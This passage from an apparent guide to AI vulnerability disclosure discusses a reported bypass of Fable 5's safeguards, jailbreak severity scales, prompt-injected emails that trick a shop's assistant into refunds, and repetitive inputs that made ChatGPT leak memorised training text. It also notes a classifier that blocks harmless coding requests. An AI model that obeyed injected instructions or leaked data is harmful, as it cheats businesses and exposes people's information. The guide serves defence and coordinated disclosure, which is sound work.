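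Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC helped develop, is a method for deciding how soon to act, based on whether anyone is already exploiting the vulnerability, how exposed the system is and how much damage would follow. The shop's decision could change once a thief exploits the flaw, while the CVSS base score would stay at 5.3. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System adjusts the CVSS score for features of agents, such as how freely they use tools, which seems sensible for an assistant that pays refunds.

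These schemes work less well for jailbreaks, which may leave the provider's servers and data untouched while giving the user text or code that helps them attack somebody else. A jailbreak's severity depends on how useful that help is. The most public argument about this so far concerned Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests.

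Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the information to officials.

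On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Press accounts of the government's reasons differ. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in the same paper, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have cited the risk without giving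 evidence for it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an unacceptable risk of such diversion is one of the legal grounds for this kind of order.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. The safeguards were the public's only protection from a model that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. Mondaq cites public reports that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. If officials believed this, they had reason to fear that any delay could help attackers. They also had no accepted scale for telling a small gap in the safeguards from a complete failure.

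The order didn't fit that danger well, though. It left Americans free to use the bypass, and it covered Mythos 5 even though Amazon's report concerned Fable 5. Officials' fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos might better explain the order's scope. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of that fear, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

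Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work regarded it as defensive research and not a jailbreak.

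These tests are good evidence that the particular outputs did little harm, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because they covered only the vulnerabilities Amazon had reported. The same bypass might have got Fable to find harder ones that the weaker models would miss. Anthropic denies that the bypass exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't say how many attempts support that conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

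More independent evidence came in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a research non-profit, describes 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It spent over $14,200 without finding one for Fable 5, but found one for Grok 4.5 for about $58. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards were strong, but a search for universal jailbreaks can miss a narrow bypass like Amazon's.

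The government allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through may contain some information, but too little detail to help an attacker.

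The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows why false alarms add up. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but blocks 1% of harmless requests. It would block about 101 of every 10,000 requests, about 100 of them harmless.

Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so by the company's own account the repair probably hindered attackers very little, while it interrupted ordinary programmers more often. The bypass was a real flaw because a safeguard failed to block something it was designed to block. But the public evidence suggests that its severity was low, and withdrawing two models from everyone for nearly three weeks was disproportionate. Evidence that the technique could unlock harder hacking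 tasks would change that judgement.

### Scoring jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that a shared scale would have helped both sides, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

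The assessor rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the ratings to get a severity level. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they can do with their existing tools. Breadth is how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn it. The assessor can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

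Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's bypass would also be rated CJS-0, so the scale turns Anthropic's argument in the dispute into a general rule. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor but describes the proposal as an attempt to write the industry's rules. The rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new shouldn't cause an emergency. But the developer shouldn't be the only one to measure capability gain, because a rating of zero ends the assessment.

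Another scheme gives very different results. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses a score called JEF. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models it affects. *RT* is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, and *FD* is the average quality of the forbidden output, scored from 0 to 1. The first row of the table below uses the numbers in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The second row changes only *BV* and *BM*. In both rows, the jailbreak works for two of three subjects, here taken to be hacking tasks, with an average quality of 0.8.

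| Invented jailbreak | JEF | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| Works on 7 of 10 models, from 3 of 5 vendors; a weaker model does the same tasks without a jailbreak | 6.95 out of 10 | CJS-0, because capability gain is zero |
| Works on 1 of 10 models, from 1 of 5 vendors; gives expert-level help that no other tool offers | 5.05 out of 10 | Up to 4 for capability gain; the level also depends on the other three ratings |

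JEF ranks the first jailbreak higher because it transfers widely, while CJS ranks it lowest because attackers gain nothing from it. JEF is useful to a bounty programme that wants to know how many vendors have a problem, and *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes it as a way to standardise triage and disclosure. CJS is more useful to someone deciding whether to withdraw a model, who needs to know what attackers would gain. A report that gives only "6.95, fairly serious" could easily lead to the wrong decision.

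In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal, though Tom's Hardware, which published the article, couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework. An assessor rates a jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines the ratings into a level from low to critical. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

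Both scales compare a jailbreak with the other tools available at the time, so its score can fall even if the model doesn't change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, produced working exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs. Mythos did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would have scored much higher in June than after GLM-5.3 appeared. Relative scoring makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it lets one company's weak safeguards lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. Assessors should therefore date each score and list the tools they used for comparison.

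## Reporting the finding to those who can fix it

Two companies might need to know about the camping shop's refund emails. The shop can switch off the refund tool in minutes, but only the model's provider can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email. The tester has to decide whom to tell, what to send them, and how long to wait before telling anyone else.

### What goes in the report

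Someone trying to reproduce a finding needs more than the model's name. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which comes in several versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, the version, the access route and, because local laws differ, the location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

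The tester's report to the shop might look like this, with all the details invented.

| Field | What the tester writes | How it helps the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System and model | Support assistant; underlying model unknown | Identifies the system to test |
| Version | Unknown; no version number visible to outsiders | Tells the shop to look it up in its own records |
| Access route | Email to the support inbox, from an address with no customer account | Rules out repairs that depend on closing accounts |
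| Settings | Plain text, in English, no attachments | Small differences can change the result |
| Dates | 27 February to 2 March 2026, with the time of each email in UTC | Lets the shop find the emails in its logs |
| Success rate | 6 refunds in 200 attempts; ten emails sent 20 times each; one email caused all six | Shows how many attempts a retest needs |
| Evidence | Full text of all ten emails, encrypted; reference numbers of six refunds on the tester's own orders | Lets the shop repeat the attack without seeing anyone else's data |
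| Impact | A stranger can trigger refunds of up to £50 without staff approval | Helps the shop decide how urgent it is |
| Other systems | Other businesses that rent the same model may be affected; not tested | Tells the shop to contact the provider |
| Publication plans | Nothing public so far; publication planned for 1 June 2026 | Sets the time available for a repair |

Writing "unknown" for the version is better than guessing, because a wrong guess could send the shop's developers to the wrong one. The report should also include the nine emails that never worked, because comparing them with the successful one may show what the weakness depends on.

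The last row is easy to leave out. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a finding is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first. Of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI study, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected this information.

Some evidence should never go in a report. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing the output may be a crime, so a tester shouldn't save or attach it. She should follow the guidance of the authorities that handle such material. Only one of the 12 systems had any guidance for reporters on this.

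Existing report formats suit faults in the software around a model better than faults in the model itself. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of servers that connect models to outside tools, used GitHub's advisory format. Each advisory listed the affected package and versions, the type of vulnerability, the steps to reproduce it, a CVSS score and a recommended fix. A report on a hosted model may have to leave the version range blank, and it has to include a success rate with the reproduction steps.

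### From first contact to publication

Suppose the tester finishes on 2 March and contacts the shop on 3 March. In her first message, she asks who should receive the details and how to send them securely. She leaves out the working attack email, because anyone with access to a shared inbox could copy it. She sends the full report as soon as she has a reply.

By 10 March the shop should confirm receipt of the report and name someone to handle it. By 17 March it should reproduce the refund or explain why it can't, and it should switch off automatic refunds in the meantime. In April the tester tries the attack on the repaired system. In mid-May she sends the shop a draft of what she plans to publish, so it can correct mistakes and point out details that would help a thief. She publishes on 1 June, 90 days after first contact.

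The beginning and end of this schedule follow common practice, but the dates in between are only a sensible plan. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) describes a similar schedule for faults in security software. The researchers contacted maintainers within 48 hours of confirming that an attack worked and allowed 90 days before publication. They offered extensions for less severe faults and for attacks with demanding prerequisites.

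Ninety days is a convention, and CERT/CC's default is 45. Repair time depends heavily on the product. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* notes that makers of internet-connected devices may have to update firmware or even replace the hardware. The shop can change its refund code for every customer at once, so 90 days is generous for that repair. Retraining the model could take the provider much longer. The tester could reasonably agree on an early publication date for the refund fault and a later one for details that would help someone attack other businesses using the same model.

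An embargo also needs a condition for ending early, such as thieves starting to use the same trick. Keeping quiet then no longer protects the shop much, and other businesses need the warning.

### When the vendor is silent or disagrees

If the shop doesn't reply, the reason is often ordinary, such as an abandoned inbox or a holiday. The tester should try another channel, then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help, and tell the shop at each step when she plans to publish. The anti-malware researchers published after 90 days if maintainers disputed the vulnerability, gave no date for a repair or didn't reply. They also made reasonable efforts to reduce the risk.

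That rule works better for software that people install than for a hosted service. Someone who learns that their anti-malware program has a security flaw can replace it or add another defence. The shop's customers can't change how it handles refund emails, but a thief who learns of the weakness can exploit it. If the shop never answers, the tester has good reason to warn other businesses about the weakness, but little reason to publish the email that works.

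Refusals are harder to handle because the vendor may be partly right. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the reasons AI vendors give in their policies for excluding findings. Eight vendors excluded findings that lacked enough demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they expected from a model. Five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the behaviour.

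A tester can often answer an objection about impact by showing what the attack does. Six refunds on her own orders are much more persuasive than a transcript of the assistant agreeing to a refund. The report also needs to state how often the attack works. Meta excludes issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which would rule out most attacks on language models if "consistently" meant every time. The refund email fails far more often than it works, but a thief would still make money from it.

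OpenAI excludes some problems because it can't fix them directly. Even if it can't fix a problem in the model, it may be able to mitigate it in the surrounding software, so the tester should ask it to.

If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, the tester can ask it to say so in the product's documentation, where businesses that build on the model will see it. A vendor that doesn't consider the behaviour a weakness also has a poor case for asking her to keep it secret. She should still warn the businesses most at risk before publishing, because they would bear the losses. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed could settle such disputes, but a tester can't count on having one.

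Vendors can also accept a report and then stop cooperating. In *Uncoordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Childs (2024) describes a flaw that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported to Microsoft in May 2024, after finding that attackers were already using it. Microsoft released a fix in July without crediting the team. Childs complains that vendors demand coordination from researchers but rarely coordinate the fix with them. He works for the team, so this is one side of the story. The vendor of a hosted model may fix a flaw without publishing an update, so a tester who hears nothing should repeat her test from time to time.

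### Advance notice and the "zero notification paradigm"

Security researchers haven't always notified those who could fix a flaw before publishing it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) contrasts coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which a finder immediately tells the public everything. According to the paper, the security community generally prefers a graded process to immediate publication.

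Machine learning developed a different custom from security. In 2020, Spring and colleagues wrote that researchers in the field worked under a "zero notification paradigm", meaning they tended to publish attacks without warning the people who developed or used the affected algorithm. Spring and colleagues expected this to clash with security's custom as soon as someone posted an attack overnight that affected a widely used product.

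The machine-learning custom made some sense for the work researchers were doing. Nobody owns gradient descent, the method used to train most models, and no list shows which products depend on it. A researcher who found a new way to mislead models trained by that method had no obvious company to notify. This excuse doesn't apply to an attack on a named translation service, and Wallace and colleagues notified the three companies whose systems they attacked that same year.

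Other researchers have since followed security's custom. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge worked on attacks that use unusual text characters to mislead language systems. They told four suppliers of large language-processing systems before publication, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. *Exposed by Design* reports 68 advisories under a 90-day embargo, of which 19 were public and 49 still secret when the paper appeared.

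Vendors have also changed their policies, though slowly. The earliest AI-related change that Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Only three vendors made such changes in 2021 and 2022 combined, but seven did in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. In 2020, a researcher with a flaw in a model to report would often have found no policy that mentioned such flaws.

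These examples are good evidence that security researchers who test named products now normally give advance notice. The evidence is weaker for machine-learning researchers in general, because the examples come mostly from people trained in security, and several concern ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues report in the FLARE-AI study that people still post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A count of how many papers attacking live models gave notice, before and after 2020, would be better evidence than examples.

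### Which findings AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their sample from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research company. Removing duplicates left 264 vendors, including model providers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building them. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the camping shop.

A search for reporting channels on each vendor's site, on bounty platforms and through search engines found 168 policies or contact pages. About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact. The remaining 36% had no public channel. Only 8% of model providers had none, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms.

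Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities explicitly. The researchers counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each kind of finding.

| Finding | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Inputs altered to cause a wrong result | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
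| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, so the difference between model extraction and prompt injection, for example, could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is clearer. Vendors mostly accept findings that threaten their own property or another customer's data, but they accept findings about what a model writes much less consistently. They most often turn away reports about content safety, which Piao and colleagues found to be the subject of most publicly reported AI incidents.

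They sorted the vendors into 46 that clarify how to report AI findings, 115 that don't mention them, and 103 "restrictive" ones. The last label is a little harsh, since 96 of those 103 had no reporting channel and very few had considered AI reports and rejected them. Some of the 115 vendors that don't mention AI findings might accept a report about a model if it showed an ordinary security failure, such as a leak of customer data.

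Payment didn't follow a clear pattern either. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI findings, 20 paid the same as they did for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than they did for most comparable ones, and four paid less.

The four largest programmes for language models divide the field differently:

- Google accepts attempts to steal a model's weights or architecture. Longpre and colleagues found that it accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations to other channels. Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and completely preventing them may be impossible.
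- Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities. It covers inputs that reliably produce highly unexpected output, which would probably include a phrase that always makes a translator drop text. In the period that Piao and colleagues studied, Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mainly to adjust rewards.
- OpenAI takes security vulnerabilities through the bounty platform Bugcrowd and has a separate form for harmful content. Its newer safety bounty covers hijacked agents but not jailbreaks.
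- Anthropic invites reports on any safety concern about Claude's behaviour, and announced a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024. It also allows people to report anonymously.

Scopes like these change often, so a tester should check the current page on the day she reports. A company usually won't pay for a finding that its bounty excludes, but it may still read the report.

### Sending one report to many places

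A tester who suspects that several models share a weakness may have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted more detail.

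The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. The table shows some of the systems, along with FLARE-AI, the reporting tool the researchers built in response.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
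| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A tester who tells only one company therefore can't assume that the others will hear about it.

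FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual material of children. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise it shows only the fields that apply to the case. For example, it would show questions about malicious use for the refund emails but not for a mistranslated stove warning with no attacker.

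FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, based on the models and products named in it. The reporter can change this selection, and can either send the report through the system or download it and send it herself.

Delivery was still incomplete when the tool was released on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, the tool produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.

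FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review the reports submitted there and, when a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This is probably the most useful connection FLARE-AI could have, because it puts a person in charge of the case instead of only sending the same file to a dozen inboxes.

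Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its developers asked security researchers to file real flaws they had already found using early versions of the form, then improved it based on their feedback. They leave a comparison with existing systems to future work. A single form also makes it easier to send bad reports to many companies at once, so companies may need better ways to sort reports.

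### When many vendors have the same weakness

Boucher and Anderson had to manage a disclosure of this kind without such a tool. They had found that unusual text characters could make the source code a human reviewer sees differ from the code the compiler processes. The attack, which they called Trojan Source, affected almost all programming languages. They told nineteen suppliers of software development tools about it, in addition to the four language-system suppliers they told about the related attack on their models.

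*Talking Trojan* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022) describes how hard it was to report to the nineteen. One vendor wanted reports through its own web form, another through an outside bounty platform, and others by email. Governments offered to help but preferred yet another platform. Many open-source projects had no way to develop a fix in private.

Boucher and Anderson also warn of a potentially dangerous conflict of incentives between commercial bounties and disclosures that involve many vendors. This is plausibly because a bounty rewards a finder for dealing with one company on that company's terms. If those terms restrict whom she can tell, she may have to choose between the payment and warning everyone else. She should read the terms before submitting anything, because she might not be able to undo the agreement afterwards.

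The four language-system providers did not respond as well as the researchers had hoped. Piao and colleagues cite the attack on language models as a case in which the finders received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time. A vulnerability in a model can thus get a weaker response than a closely related one in ordinary software, even when the same people report both.

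The order in which a tester tells vendors depends on which of them need another vendor's fix first. If many products use one company's model, that company should normally hear first, since the others may be unable to fix anything until it acts. Companies that can fix their products independently should all hear at about the same time, so that none gets an unfair advantage. A coordinator is especially useful when several vendors are involved, because it already has contacts and can judge whom to include. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for such disclosures.

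Every extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. If each of nineteen suppliers independently had a 2% chance of leaking the secret during the embargo, the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. The 2% is a guess, but the calculation shows why a tester might leave out a small company that couldn't act on the warning. The parties should agree beforehand what they'll do if the secret gets out. Usually that means publishing the available mitigations immediately, even if some repairs aren't ready.

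When a weakness affects several vendors, they rarely finish their repairs at the same time. Boucher and Anderson gave everyone 99 days, according to The Record's *New Trojan Source attack impacts compilers for most programming languages*. On the day they published, the Rust programming language team had released its repair, while others still expected to release theirs in the following days. A vendor that releases its repair early can reveal the weakness to anyone who studies the changes, but if it waits for the others, its own users stay exposed.

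This problem is less severe with hosted language services because outsiders can't read the changes to the provider's code. A fast provider can usually repair its service quietly while slower ones finish their own repairs. Developers of downloadable models, however, can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, so some copies will remain vulnerable after any deadline.

### A central office for AI flaws

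Longpre and Appel, summarising a 2025 paper with 34 authors, called for shared infrastructure to coordinate reports. The paper proposed a disclosure coordination centre for AI, which would receive a report, identify the affected companies and pass it on to them. Carnegie Mellon University already does some of this work. It set up an AI security incident response team in 2023, partly to coordinate responses to AI incidents across the community, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024).

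The case for an independent centre is strongest when an attack transfers between models. A tester may not know which companies are affected, and each company has a commercial reason to keep quiet about its own weakness. The centre could tell all of them without revealing who reported the attack. It could also notice when apparently separate reports describe the same attack.

The main objection is that a store of attacks that still work would be an attractive target for thieves, a risk Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in the FLARE-AI paper. The risk could be greater for language models than for ordinary software because companies often can't patch a learned behaviour, so a stolen jailbreak might stay useful for a long time. A jailbreak that works on models from several companies would be especially valuable.

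FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally. That protects the reporting tool, but every recipient still has a copy, so a report sent to twelve organisations can be stolen from twelve places. A centre with good security might be safer than a dozen inboxes. It could keep the working inputs encrypted and separate from the descriptions, limit who can read them, and delete them once they're no longer needed. Someone outside the centre would still need to check that it did these things, particularly if governments or large AI companies paid for it.

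On balance, a centre seems worth having, as long as it stores as little as possible. A good description is often enough for a company to start looking for a weakness, and the centre could release the working inputs only to companies that need them to fix it.

### What the law requires in 2026

The European rules discussed here apply to companies and do not oblige independent testers to report what they find. They also leave large gaps for hosted language services.

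The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems, requires developers and system operators to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. The requirement covers both hosted services and models that people download, so it fits the shop's assistant and its provider well. However, the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires a company to follow it.

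The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy.

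The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs in order to work. It would normally cover a phone chat app and the maker's own servers behind it. It generally would not cover a language service that people reach only through a website or an API. The EU leaves most such services to the NIS2 directive, which has separate rules for reporting incidents.

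Even for a phone app, the tester's report wouldn't trigger the duty to notify the authorities within 24 hours. That duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and she tested with permission. If the company searched its logs after reading her report and found that thieves had exploited the same vulnerability, it would have to notify the authorities.

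Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which involve harm that has already happened. They must normally report within 15 days, and sooner for deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 has little practical effect in 2026. Even when the rules apply, a shop's support chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

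Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more for the largest hosted models. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, whether people download the model or use it through an API. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause such harm doesn't qualify, however high its severity score.

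A report through FLARE-AI doesn't fulfil any of these duties. FLARE-AI's developers describe it as a tool for coordination rather than legal compliance, and it doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators. A company that receives a report through it and discovers an exploited vulnerability still has to notify the authorities itself.

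## Repairing the system and checking that the repair holds

By mid-March the camping shop has reproduced the tester's refund email and switched off automatic refunds. The trick no longer works, but staff now approve every refund by hand, the work the assistant was supposed to save. The team must choose a repair and check whether it works before turning automatic refunds back on.

### How deep a repair goes

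Repairs range from blocking a single message to redesigning the system so that the model can't reach the money. The times in the table are rough guesses and would differ between companies.

| Repair | In the shop | Speed and cost | Side effects | What an adapting attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one input | Reject the email that worked | Minutes; almost free | Almost none | Reword the email |
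| Add a filter | Hold back emails that a classifier finds suspicious | Days; a small charge for each email | Delays some genuine emails | Keep rewording until one gets through |
| Limit or remove a feature | Stop the assistant from starting refunds by email | Hours or days; more staff time | Customers who email wait longer | Try the chat window or the product catalogue |
| Retrain the model | The provider trains the model to ignore instructions in emails | Weeks or months; expensive | May change the model's other behaviour | Look for wordings that the training didn't cover |
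| Redesign the system | The model fills in a form, and ordinary code decides on the refund | Days or weeks of a developer's time | Some refunds take longer | Put false details in the form, or fool the staff who approve payments |

A deeper repair can be quicker than a shallow one. The shop can rewrite its own refund code sooner than the provider can retrain a model, and the new code will protect the shop even if the retraining never happens. The team can also block the tester's email today and redesign the system next month. The danger is that somebody closes the report once the email stops working, and nobody gets round to the redesign.

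### Training text recovered from ChatGPT

A model can memorise passages of its training data word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that a kind of repetitive input made ChatGPT drop its usual chat style and print some of these passages. With only query access and $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

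To rule out invented text, the researchers searched about nine terabytes of public web data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% of the outputs contained memorised details.

The team noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 but didn't realise until 31 July that the output was training text, according to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and waited the usual 90 days before publishing it on 28 November.

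Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to filter out inputs of the kind the paper described. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reported that a variant of the input got past the filter and recovered memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood worked on security at Dropbox, a file-storage company that used OpenAI's models. They found the variant in January 2024 and told OpenAI on the 24th, and by the 29th the filter blocked it too.

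Five days is very quick, and the filter barely affected ordinary users because few people have a reason to send such inputs. But the first version blocked the published exploit and missed a closely related one. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had warned about this in November, comparing such a filter to a firewall that rejects web requests containing one particular database command, which leaves the database open to other commands. The underlying vulnerability was that the model had memorised its training data and that unusual inputs could make it diverge from its chat training. A filter on inputs changes neither, so it mitigates the vulnerability without fixing it.

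Nasr and colleagues had also measured how well chat training hid the memorised text. They gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and asked for the rest. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 3.5% of cases. A related model with less chat training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so in 75%. A company that tested only the chat model in the ordinary way would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

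Removing duplicates from the training data of the Pythia family of public models reduced the total amount of recoverable text only slightly, even though models tend to memorise text they see many times. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to how coarsely the duplicates were removed, so retraining on more carefully deduplicated data might be a better repair.

Similar behaviour turned up in another company's model two years later. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini resisted. The researchers didn't try to recover training text this way because they considered it too expensive, given that earlier work on a Gemini model had found that less than 1% of the diverging output was memorised.

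### A production model's final layer

The attack on ChatGPT recovered training data, while the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered some of a model's weights.

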